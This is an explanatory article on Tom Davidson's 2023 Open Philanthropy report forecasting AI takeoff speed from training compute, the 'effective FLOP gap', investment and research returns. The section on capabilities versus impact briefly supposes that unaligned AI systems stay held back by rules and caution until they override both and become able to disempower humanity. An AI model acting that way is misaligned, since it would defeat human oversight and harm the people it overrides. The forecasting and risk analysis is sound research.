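# Open Philanthropy's 2023 compute-centric model of AI takeoff and its part in the funder's judgment of urgency

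## What was the report, and what was it meant to find out?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being able to do a modest part of the world's mental work to being able to do all of it. A takeoff of one month would leave people almost no time to react, while one spread over many decades might feel like ordinary technical progress. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a long report called *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. It tried to estimate how many years would pass between AI being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to automate 100%.

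The framework is compute-centric because Davidson assumes that researchers could have trained a fully capable AI with the methods of 2020, given enough computing power, or "compute". On that assumption, better methods only reduce the amount of compute needed.

### The funder and its worldview reports

Open Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give, and for most of its life it worked mainly with Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017, *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving*). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*).

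Open Philanthropy's interest in AI predates the current boom. In March 2015 it named risks from AI a priority cause, and a first survey of the subject, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), came out that August. The same year it recommended $1,186,000 for a research competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, after its staff judged that the competition had drawn more good proposals than Elon Musk's $6 million would cover. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation and led it for many years, announced that AI risk would be a major priority for that year. His post also defined "transformative AI", a term that recurs in the funder's writing, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

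Funding work on a danger that may be decades away means relying on beliefs that are hard to check. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky proposed examining these beliefs through "worldview investigations". Research staff would identify debatable views that drove the choice of causes, work through the arguments for and against them, and write these up so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. He wrote that the organisation would consider it a major benefit if the investigations changed its mind.

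Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that the work was slow because its questions drew on several fields and didn't fit the methods of any. Analysts had to get up to speed on whole literatures without hope of becoming experts in them. The team narrowed its AI work to whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades, and it hired Davidson to help. Joe Carlsmith wrote on how much computing power matches a human brain, Ajeya Cotra on when transformative AI might arrive, and Davidson on estimating that date from the record of other technologies. The takeoff report followed Davidson's 2021 study of whether AI could cause explosive economic growth.

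These reports carried their authors' names and did not set policy. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* includes the takeoff report and states that the organisation has no "institutional view" on AI, because its programme staff often disagree. Davidson's estimate was therefore that of one analyst, and its publication alone does not show whether it influenced anyone who controlled grants.

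### Bio Anchors, and what it left out

Davidson built on Cotra's report, usually called Bio Anchors (for "biological anchors"). Cotra posted it in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate takes place. A "timeline" in this literature is an estimate of the date by which AI of some stated ability will exist.

The method starts from the amount of computation needed to train an AI system. Developers train modern systems through an enormous amount of trial and error, and every trial requires arithmetic. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. That total rises with the size of the system and the length of the task it attempts. Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains how Cotra handled each. She based the system's size on the human brain, assuming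 it would be about ten times as large. For the task, she considered a range from things a person does in a second to things that take months, since a million attempts at a month-long project require vastly more computation than a million attempts at naming the animal in a photograph. Technical reviewers found this treatment of tasks the most contentious part of the analysis.

Together these give a training requirement, the number of FLOP it would take to train the AI in question with 2020 algorithms. At the high end of the range, that training would have cost something like a million trillion dollars when Karnofsky wrote in 2021, far more than the wealth of the world. But computing gets cheaper, algorithms get more efficient, and AI companies' budgets grow. The forecast date is when those budgets can cover the cost of training. Cotra did not know the true requirement, so she assigned probabilities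 to many possible values and got a probability for each year. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she later gave the result as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

In this model, hardware and algorithms improve at steady rates, regardless of what AI can do at the time. If AI became able to do half the work of designing chips, for example, chips would still improve at the same rate as before. Karnofsky had recognized this problem. One reason he gave for why Bio Anchors might put the date too late was that AI that was not yet transformative could earn a lot of money or help researchers make computing cheaper, which would make the larger training run affordable sooner.

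Davidson built his model around that aside. The post that announced his draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), describes two major changes to Cotra's scheme. Progress in hardware and algorithms depends on how much people spend on research, and AI takes over part of that research before it can do everything.

Once AI helps build its successors, the years just before full automation need their own forecast. Two people who agree that AI will match human professionals in 2040 can still disagree about 2037. One might expect AI to be doing a third of office work by then, while the other expects little more than good chatbots. They agree on the timeline but disagree about takeoff speed. An earlier timeline can even come with a slower takeoff. If partial automation turns out to be easier but the training requirement for the final system stays fixed, AI starts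 to speed up research earlier. The final system then arrives sooner, but takeoff lasts longer because it is measured from an earlier start.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "takeoff" to mean the time between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Davidson used it for the earlier period, up to human level, because he thought the more important disagreement was about that period.

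### What counts as 20%

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any work that a human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. His example in the full text, the *Takeoff speeds report*, is a plumber, who has to see and hear the problem, choose a plan and decide from second to second what to do next.

To speak of a percentage of tasks he needs a way to weigh one against another, and he uses pay:

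weight of a task = what people earned in 2020 while doing it ÷ everything people earned in 2020

Davidson weights each cognitive task by its share of the world's pay, so "20% of cognitive tasks" means a fifth of them by wages. If 2% of the world's pay went to time spent proofreading, for example, proofreading would count for 2%. He concedes that the share will be hard to measure in practice, and that a list fixed in 2020 leaves out the tasks that the economy keeps adding.

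AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their work around it, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. This excludes AI that could do a job only after organisations spent a decade reorganising their work around it. To "automate" a task, there must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace the people doing it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated email only when it can write more than a billion equally useful ones a day. In Davidson's simulations, this extra requirement rarely limits automation.

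He leaves the price of running the AI out of the definition because a rough calculation suggests it would be competitive with many wages. A powerful AI chip rented for about $1 an hour, and a common estimate of the brain's computing power equals about ten such chips, so that much computing power would cost about $10 an hour. He notes that a system might still be very expensive to run when it first masters a task.

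Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It may be a single system or many specialised ones working together.

The remaining terms describe the distance to AGI. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so four OOMs are a factor of 10,000. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, with 2020 as the baseline. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶ effective FLOP, one OOM more, with no extra physical computation. This lets Davidson measure better algorithms and bigger data centres on the same scale. It also commits him to the view that a big enough data centre running the old algorithms could do anything that better algorithms make possible.

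Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, a threshold he calls fairly arbitrary. One or two isolated successes, such as driverless cars, could be enough to reach 5%. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the world, and much of the change he wanted to time would be over. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so a fifth of that labour is worth about $10 trillion. He adds that this figure is somewhat high, since many tasks are partly physical. Estimates of the AI market when he wrote ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and he inferred that AI could not yet readily automate even 1% of cognitive tasks. By the end of takeoff, AI could replace all human cognitive output, and Davidson believed that such AI would very likely be able to disempower humanity permanently.

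### Ability and effect

All of this concerns what Davidson calls capabilities takeoff, the growth in what AI could do. He separates it from impact takeoff, the growth in AI's actual effect on the economy or on another domain such as military power.

The obvious way to measure AI's impact is by economic output. The *Takeoff speeds report* offers one such measure, the time it takes world economic growth to rise from 5% a year to 20%. It also gives a test from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. As a rough historical comparison, Davidson estimates that no doubling of world output since 1913 has come more than twice as fast as the one before. He thought the question of AI's impact was probably more important than that of its capabilities but harder to forecast, and he put his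 main effort into capabilities. Output can stall for lack of physical inputs, because thinking can't replace materials such as those in a house, and economic signs may appear long after AI has become dangerous.

In his announcement of the draft, Davidson wrote that whether AI's capabilities or its impact would grow faster depends on whether developers manage to align AI, meaning to make it act as they intend. If they do, he weakly expected impact to lag. AI might go from being able to do 20% of economic tasks to all of them in about three years, while its actual use spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95% over about ten. His reasons were that new technologies usually take decades to affect economic growth, that workers and firms facing replacement would resist, and that people would be slow to let AI make decisions even when it was good at them. He expected much less delay within AI research,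 because regulation restricts it less and AI companies want the help.

If AI is not aligned, the order is reversed. Rules and caution limit its effect until AI systems find that they can override both, and then most of the impact arrives at once. Davidson estimated a probability of about 15% that AI would become able to disempower humanity while its economic effect was still below $3 trillion a year, and called that number especially shaky. Still, anyone planning to wait for AI to show up in growth statistics had reason to worry that they would find out too late.

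### From spreadsheet to publication

Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, as someone heavily involved in the engineering recalled. He spent the following year adding features, answering feedback and checking how much the results depended on his assumptions. The same person recalled that a basically final version existed well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This timing is relevant to a later dispute over whether the funder held the report back.

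Davidson credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas. He also thanks 27 people for feedback, including Karnofsky and Cotra, so senior colleagues at the funder knew the argument before the final version came out. Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends, coded the simulation, which is called the Full Takeoff Model.

The public draft appeared on 23 January 2023, when Epoch's website for the model was already running. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a "playground" where visitors can enter their own assumptions and see how the forecast changes, alongside the results of 10,000 runs with varied inputs. In March, Davidson presented the draft at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, which posted the recording as *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The summary on Open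 Philanthropy's site is dated 27 June 2023.

Davidson's best guess was that AGI would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Across 10,000 runs of the model, the median time from 20% automation to 100% was about three years.

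## How much harder is full automation than partial automation?

The factor of 10,000 is Davidson's best guess at what he calls the effective FLOP gap, the distance in his model between the start of takeoff and AGI. The speed is the rate at which developers increase the effective compute of their largest training run, so

years of takeoff ≈ effective FLOP gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs gained per year

At half an OOM a year, a gap of 4 OOMs would take eight years to cross, a gap of 1 would take two, and a gap of 8 would take sixteen. Davidson considered anything from about 1 to 8 plausible, so the size of the gap could determine whether takeoff was sudden or gradual. Nobody could measure the gap in 2023, because neither AGI nor AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work existed yet. He had to infer it from weaker AI, from brains and from the way people organise work.

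### The upper limit

As long as existing AI can't do 20% of tasks, the gap has to be smaller than the distance from existing AI to AGI. To calculate that distance, Davidson needed a training requirement for AGI. He took Cotra's median for transformative AI, 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and added one OOM because he expected AGI to be harder to build. The result, 10³⁶ FLOP, is the best guess he fed into the model. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which he believed was the figure for PaLM, a language model from Google:

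10³⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 3 × 10¹¹, or about 11.5 OOMs

The AI of 2022 was also far from doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work. Davidson had experimented with OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had looked at research on how performance improves with scale. He judged that even a training run of about 10²⁷ FLOP, 300 times larger than PaLM's, would not produce AI that could do 20% of tasks. This lowers the limit to 9 OOMs.

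The *Takeoff speeds report* also estimates the starting point from AI's economic value, which had been doubling roughly every two years. The largest training run had grown about tenfold over the same two years. Davidson assumed, generously, that the systems of July 2022 could already do 1% of tasks. Getting from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings, which means a little over four OOMs at about one OOM per doubling. This puts the starting point above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the gap below about 7.5 OOMs. His published summary gives 7.5 OOMs for the PaLM comparison, but the correct figure there is 11.5.

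All these limits assume that AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP. If it needed only 10³⁰, the distance from PaLM would be 5.5 OOMs, and Davidson's best guess for the gap would fall to 2 or 3. If it needed 10³⁸ or more, his guess would rise to 5 or 6. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a forum post, puts the requirement much lower. It estimates that a human brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty years of learning, and predicts that AGI will need about as much training compute as GPT-4. At 10²⁵ FLOP, AGI would have been only half an OOM beyond PaLM. In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter argues that models of the 2020 type can't reason abstractly and that more compute won't fix this. If this is right, the 10³⁶ figure is meaningless and there is no upper limit to calculate.

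In his strongest case for a slow takeoff, Davidson suggests using the gap to set a minimum for the training requirement. Someone who thinks that 20% automation will take 10³⁰ FLOP, and who finds the evidence for a gap of 8 OOMs convincing, should conclude that AGI will take 10³⁸ FLOP rather than shrink the gap to fit the very uncertain requirement from Bio Anchors.

### What more training had bought

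GPT-3's training used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2's, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). It used roughly 100 times as much arithmetic, and Davidson assumed that better algorithms contributed another factor of 3. His "extremely rough sense" was that once AI could do 20% of language tasks, two more improvements of that size would let it do all of them, which puts the gap at 5 OOMs of effective compute.

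This is a judgment about how much better one early language model seemed than another, and he acknowledged that people may be poor at noticing differences in intelligence between systems that are all much less intelligent than they are. He also lowered the figure to 4 because developers had found a more efficient way to train models. In 2022, DeepMind had shown with its Chinchilla model that training data should grow in proportion to model size. He then raised the figure to about 5 because human work involves more than language.

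In Go, about 2,800 points on the Elo scale of playing strength separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Each doubling of training compute gave DeepMind's AlphaGo 300 to 700 points, so crossing this range of human ability would take four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. Because almost nobody pays an intermediate amateur to play, the range could instead start just below professional level, which cuts the distance to 1,400 points and the estimate to between 0.5 and 1.5 OOMs.

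In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer of the draft argued that this was the wrong kind of evidence, because AI had already passed the best humans in some fields while barely starting on others. The time AI took to go from weak to strong play in Go doesn't show how much harder medicine is than Go. The objection seems right, and it also applies to the GPT comparison, though less strongly because so much office work is done through language.

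Comparisons between different kinds of task fit the question better. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had projected how later GPT models would score on a set of language benchmarks. The first benchmark passed 90% about 4 OOMs before the last on one projection, and about 5 on another. Davidson left out a benchmark that closely resembled the models' training, which brought the figure to 4, and subtracted 1 more for Chinchilla-style training. He then added 2 because paid work varies far more in difficulty than benchmarks, which designers choose to be challenging for current models. The result was again about 5.

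He also found a difference in training compute between learning from text and learning by trial and error. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, was about the same size as the first GPT model but took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, compared with 10¹⁹ for GPT, a difference of more than 4 OOMs. If some jobs need AlphaStar's kind of training and others need only GPT's, the whole difference counts toward the gap. The reviewer noted that it might add to the spread among language tasks, for a total of more than 8 OOMs.

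### Brain size and IQ

The evidence for a narrow gap comes mostly from biology. Davidson's reading of the research was that a brain 10% larger goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is the same as about 24 successive increases of 10%, so

24 × 4.5 ≈ 110 IQ points

That would take someone from an IQ of 45 to 155, which he thought was enough to go from under 20% of cognitive tasks to nearly all of them. Under the Chinchilla rule, an AI model ten times as large needs ten times as much data, so training it takes 100 times as much compute, or 2 OOMs. But people with larger brains don't get ten times as much experience. Counting only the brain's own computation gives 1 OOM, and using a smaller IQ range, from 70 to 125, reduces that to half an OOM.

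Davidson called this extrapolation heroic. The correlation comes from living people, whose brain sizes differ by far less than a factor of ten, and it doesn't show that larger brains caused the higher scores. The reviewer also objected to applying the Chinchilla rule within one species. The rule has some support across species, since animals with more neurons in the cortex take longer to mature. At about two weeks old, cats understand that a hidden object still exists, while humans take about eight months. The reviewer knew of no such pattern among people and would have halved the estimate.

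Comparisons with other animals give a wider range. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and Davidson allowed another factor of three for better "software". If these differences account for the gap between doing 20% and 100% of tasks, that gap is 1 to 2 OOMs. If rats bred for the purpose could do 20%, which he said was "not crazy", the gap is 4 to 6 OOMs. Both estimates have little evidence behind them, because nobody knows what share of office work a chimpanzee or a rat could do if evolution had shaped it for the job.

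The reviewer expected enlarged primate brains to overtake people at everything at about the same time, because a chimpanzee's brain works much like a human's. A deeper reason to doubt that brains tell us much about AI is that AI has a different design and training, and a different mix of abilities. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, but someone with an IQ of 45 can't do it in their head. Davidson conceded in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that both the IQ and the chimpanzee arguments assume intelligence lies on a single scale. The two arguments therefore set at most a loose minimum for the gap.

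### Half-automated jobs and long projects

The difficulty of automating only part of a job also suggests that the gap between partial and full automation is narrow. Giving a presentation, for example, involves research, planning, writing, checking and speaking. An AI that can write the slides from a well-organised plan isn't much help if somebody first has to produce the plan in the right format. Davidson imagined an economy of 100 small tasks in which every job requires 90 of them, and employers can't bring AI into a job until it can do 80 of the 90. If AI masters the tasks in random order, most jobs reach that threshold when it has mastered nearly 90 of the 100, so partial automation arrives just before full automation.

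History suggests that employers do automate parts of jobs. The economists Freund and Mann write that automation has historically changed the tasks within jobs long before it eliminated the jobs. Weavers kept working in large numbers after the power loom arrived, but they spent more of their time fixing machines and coordinating several looms. This weakens the argument without refuting it. Davidson agreed that businesses reorganise around new technology, but said that it typically takes them decades. His definition counts a task only if employers could make the change within a year, so a slow reorganisation like the weavers' would not count towards the 20%, and the gap would start later and be narrower. But this narrowing comes from the one-year rule and doesn't mean that the remaining tasks are any easier for AI.

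The gap may be larger, however, if full automation requires training on long projects. Bio Anchors used the term "horizon length" for how long a system must work, on average, before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Suppose ten-second tasks are enough to train AI for a fifth of the world's work, while AGI has to practise on tasks that take a month. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, so with the same model size and number of attempts, training AGI would take about 260,000 times as much compute, or more than 5 OOMs. Going from one-second tasks to one-year tasks would increase the compute by 7.5 OOMs.

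Davidson gave this argument little weight. He thought the concept was debatable and didn't know whether the two systems would need such different training. A system that learned to run long projects by practising their parts would avoid most of the extra compute. He took the argument more seriously in scenarios where training AGI requires a very large amount of compute, because a need for month-long practice is one of the likelier reasons for such a requirement.

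### How the estimates became 4

Davidson scored each kind of evidence from 1 to 5 for how much it should count.

| Evidence | Estimate of the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of the AI of 2022 | Lowers that limit to about 9 OOMs | 3 |
| Compute needed for different kinds of task | About 5 OOMs | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
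| Brain size across species | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller | 4 |
| Long-horizon training | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |

His summary merges the two brain estimates into one of about 2 OOMs. He chose his overall figure of 4 by judgment and gave no formula, but it is close to a weighted average. The average of the five rows that have their own number is about 4.2.

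The reviewer thought averaging was a mistake, because several of these figures are minimums. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5, then the gap is at least 5, not the average of 3.5. This is a good objection to letting the brain figures lower the estimate, but it doesn't establish 5 as the answer, because the benchmark figure isn't a strict minimum. It covers the whole distance from the easiest test to the hardest, while the gap begins only after AI has mastered the easiest fifth of paid work. The trouble with half-automated jobs would shrink the gap further, by an amount Davidson didn't try to calculate.

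In the best-guess version of the model, AI can perform 20% of tasks after a training run of 10³² effective FLOP and all of them after 10³⁶, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. The model interpolates the requirements for levels of automation in between. For the 10,000 runs with varied inputs, Davidson rejected combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research and development. Combining a low requirement for full automation with a large gap implies this, so removing these cases lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

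### A list of tasks from 2020

The percentages depend on what people earned for each task in 2020. When technology makes a task cheap, its share of total pay usually falls, as may have happened to translation with machine translation. The reviewer suggested rerunning the analysis with pay data from 2000 or 2010 to see whether the forecast depends partly on the choice of year.

Davidson gave a more extreme example. Most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and he thought machines might since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of that time, using methods that brought nobody close to automating the rest. Measured against the tasks of 1700, the world could therefore have passed 20% automation generations ago and still be far from 100%. AI might likewise do 20% of the work of 2020 by fairly simple means, which would leave a wide gap between that point and full automation.

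People also move on to work that no list from 2020 includes. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists Autor and Thompson (2026) consider two futures. In one, new work replaces old work and the skills employers want change quickly. In the other, cheaper and more capable machines remove the economic value of human expertise. It is hard to tell these futures apart using a fixed list, since the old tasks disappear in both. This problem is worse at 20% than at 100%. AI that matched professionals at everything people did in 2020 could probably learn most new jobs too, but AI that had mastered a fifth of the old list might be doing much less than a fifth of the work people were by then paid for.

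### Strong at some tasks, weak at others

The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising flood. In Davidson's version, each task's area is proportional to its pay, and the reviewer suggested that height represent the orders of magnitude of compute AI needs to master the task. The effective FLOP gap is then how far the water must rise, after covering a fifth of the land, to cover the highest peak. The gap is small if the land is a gently sloping plain and large if it is mostly lowlands with a few high mountains.

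According to Davidson, a task is easier for AI to automate if it resembles what the model did in training, if there are plenty of examples to learn from, if mistakes do little harm, or if checking an answer is easier than finding one. Progress in 2025 and 2026 has followed this pattern, with some of AI's most striking advances coming in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often do the checking.

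This counts against the brain comparisons, which assume that ability rises evenly, and it makes a gap of 4 OOMs or more look more likely than one of 1 or 2. But success on famously hard problems may automate very little of the work people are paid to do. Research mathematicians earn a tiny share of the world's pay, so an AI that did all their work would barely raise the percentage automated, though one that did all programming would raise it more.

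Uneven progress shows the order in which AI masters tasks, but the gap between partial and full automation depends on how much compute separates those tasks. If most of the remaining tasks share one obstacle, such as staying reliable through months of work, removing it could let AI master them all at about the same time. The reviewer thought that if a model like Davidson's applied, the gap was probably wider than 4 OOMs and takeoff could be slower than Davidson forecast. But the reviewer also saw a good chance of a similar jump, in which some new prompting method or model design would take AI to full automation before 2030.

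## How quickly would investment and AI's own work close the gap?

To estimate how fast developers would enlarge their biggest training runs, Davidson split effective compute into three quantities:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

"Software" here means the efficiency of training algorithms, and FLOP per dollar measures the quality of the hardware. If algorithms become 1.4 times as efficient in a year, chips do 1.3 times as much work per dollar, and the budget doubles, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 1.3 × 2, or about 3.6.

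Because the quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending

Davidson's growth rates are all instantaneous, which means they treat growth as compounding at every moment rather than once a year. At an instantaneous rate of 100%, something grows about 2.7-fold in a year, not twofold. Dividing the rate by the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, converts it to orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. This conversion is exact only for instantaneous rates.

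The *Takeoff speeds report* first works out what Bio Anchors would imply. Cotra had spending, FLOP per dollar and software each initially growing at about 28% a year. That adds up to 84%, or 0.36 OOMs, a year, so 4 OOMs take 11 years. Once a single run costs 1% of American GDP, Cotra's spending grows at only 3% a year, and the same gap takes 15 years. Davidson expected a faster crossing because he thought people would invest far more in AI once they saw what it could earn.

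The reviewer of the draft doubted that software and hardware simply multiply. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer cites measurements comparing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. If that pattern continued from runs of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10³⁶, a fixed multiplier would understate the benefit of this one change about 150-fold, or by a little over 2 OOMs. Nobody can check an extrapolation over twelve OOMs, but if good ideas are generally worth more in bigger runs, software will close the gap faster than Davidson's equation implies.

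### Wake-up

When Davidson wrote, the world was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI. He believed that systems well short of AGI could add tens of trillions a year to the world economy. He reasoned that governments, armed forces and large technology companies would at some point notice the difference and start investing as fast as they could. He called this "wake-up".

In the model, investment starts growing faster at "wake-up", when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, although a footnote on Open Philanthropy's page gives 3%. Both figures are below the 20% at which takeoff starts, so investment is already growing faster by then. Davidson suggested that companies might reinvest their AI revenue or that impressive demonstrations might attract outside money. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post explaining the model to lay readers, starts with the demonstrations,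 which it expects to be rigged. Davidson modelled neither the reinvestment nor the demonstrations. In the simulation, the growth rates simply change when AI reaches the threshold, an assumption he called "hacky".

Davidson thought that after wake-up, supply rather than willingness to pay would limit investment. Nobody could have bought $100 billion of AI chips in 2022, since Nvidia, the main seller, took in only about $10 billion a year from data centres. Offering more money would mostly have raised prices. The *Takeoff speeds report* therefore tries to estimate how fast the world could build factories and train researchers. It treats "dollars spent" as the number of chips and "FLOP per dollar" as the power of each chip, so that a rise in chip prices alone doesn't count as growth. Davidson admitted that this part of his framework "feels conceptually confused", because a new factory often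 makes both more chips and better ones.

### More chips, and more of them in one place

Spending on the largest training run is the world's spending on chips multiplied by the share of those chips that the run uses. To estimate how fast total chip spending could grow, Davidson looked at how fast output had grown where demand was not the main constraint. The revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips, had been growing at 14% to 29% a year. Countries in the Second World War mostly increased their munitions output by 20% to 45% a year, but the supply chain for chips is far more complicated. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, and if the number of factories could double in that time, it would grow at 14% to 35% a year.

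He settled on 22% annual growth in global chip spending, which doubles it about every three years, and said he would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%. He called his investment numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

The share of chips used in a single run could grow much faster, because in 2022 it was tiny. Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, estimated for Davidson that the world's stand-alone graphics chips could do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. Counting the weaker processors in phones and other devices made the total ten times larger. Davidson thought one training run might realistically use a tenth of the year's total, for instance by taking 30% of the world's compute for four months. That would be 3 to 4 orders of magnitude more than the largest run at the time.

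He expected much of that room to be gone by 2030. He guessed that developers would by then be spending about 400 times as much on their largest run, while world spending on the relevant chips would have risen only about fivefold. The largest run's share of chip spending would then have risen about 80-fold, leaving room for another 1 to 2 orders of magnitude.

From 2012 to 2018, the share had risen by an OOM every 18 months. Davidson guessed that after wake-up it would take about two years per OOM, because linking ever more chips into one system is a harder engineering problem. But his published figures for this rate are inconsistent. Open Philanthropy's page gives the expected growth as "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)". Tripling every year is an instantaneous rate of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, or 110%, whereas at 72% the share only slightly more than doubles each year. The full text has the same conflict,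 with 110% where Davidson derives the estimate and about 75% where he adds up his results. The share rises tenfold in 2.1 years at 110% and in 3.2 years at 72%.

If the gap is small, this source of growth alone could produce a very fast takeoff. Davidson imagined a company buying most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and training a system 100 times larger than any before it. With a gap of 2 OOMs, that purchase alone would take AI from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. One way to prevent such a jump would be to make training runs bigger early, while AI is still weak, leaving no room for a sudden increase later. Davidson didn't recommend this because it might also trigger wake-up and make AGI arrive years sooner.

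### Research that keeps getting harder

To forecast better chips and better algorithms, Davidson used what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. In an endogenous model, technology improves because people do research, and not at a rate the modeller fixes in advance, as in Bio Anchors. The "semi" refers to a handicap: each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so progress keeps up its pace only while research effort keeps growing. The core of the model is one rule:

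each time cumulative research doubles, the technology doubles r times

Cumulative research is all the research ever done in the field, and r measures the returns to it. If r is 1, doubling the technology takes as much new research as the field has already done, and if r is higher, it takes less.

For hardware, the *Takeoff speeds report* compares money spent on semiconductor research with FLOP per dollar. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending grew at 5.4% a year and the FLOP per dollar of graphics chips grew at 28%:

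r = 28% ÷ 5.4% ≈ 5.2

Each doubling of cumulative research has produced roughly five doublings in FLOP per dollar of hardware. Doubling FLOP per dollar therefore requires cumulative research to grow by about 14%, and each doubling takes about 14% more research than the one before. By the same calculation, returns fell from 7.1 doublings per doubling of research between 1970 and 2008 to 4.3 between 2008 and 2018. The simulation makes this ratio, r, fall towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

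Davidson guessed that spending on hardware research would grow 17% a year after wake-up, up from about 4% or 5%. For comparison, American defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and the research budgets of Nvidia and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, grew 17% to 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. If cumulative research also grew 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow at 5.2 × 17%, or 88% a year, and double about every nine months.

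But cumulative research responds slowly to a bigger budget, because decades of past research form a large base. Suppose yearly spending has long grown at 5%. Total spending to date is then about 20 times the current year's budget, so one year's budget adds 5% to it. If yearly spending then grows at 17% for eight years, the budget becomes 3.9 times as large, but the total reaches about 37 of the original budgets, so a year's spending adds only about 10.5%. In Davidson's forecast, FLOP per dollar therefore keeps doubling about every three years at first, and its growth speeds up only gradually.

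He suspected that this was too slow. Research budgets might more than double in a single step after wake-up, before settling into steady growth. In the example above, a sudden doubling would immediately raise the growth of cumulative research from 5% to 10%, a rate that steady growth takes more than seven years to reach. He held back from assuming such a jump because he wasn't sure the field could use so much money well at once.

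### Better algorithms

The evidence on software is much weaker. Nobody can measure how many FLOP it would take to train AGI in successive years, so Davidson used image recognition as a stand-in. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months, which is a growth rate of 52%. For research effort he used estimates by the economist Tamay Besiroglu, who had counted researchers publishing in computer vision, adjusted for their pay, and found growth of about 20% a year. Dividing 52% by 20% gives an r of about 2.5.

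Davidson halved r from 2.5 to 1.25. Like Cotra, he thought researchers would improve more slowly at training AGI, which nobody has done yet, than at image recognition, where they can quickly test ideas. But he acknowledged that other benchmarks showed similar or faster progress, and that some new algorithms save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Keeping r at 2.5 would have moved the model's AGI date about three years earlier and made takeoff faster.

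If software doubles 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research, each doubling of software requires about 74% more research than the last, compared with 14% for hardware. Davidson expected spending on software research to grow at 25% a year after wake-up, slightly faster than before. Software would then improve at about 31% a year (1.25 × 25%), doubling about every 2.2 years.

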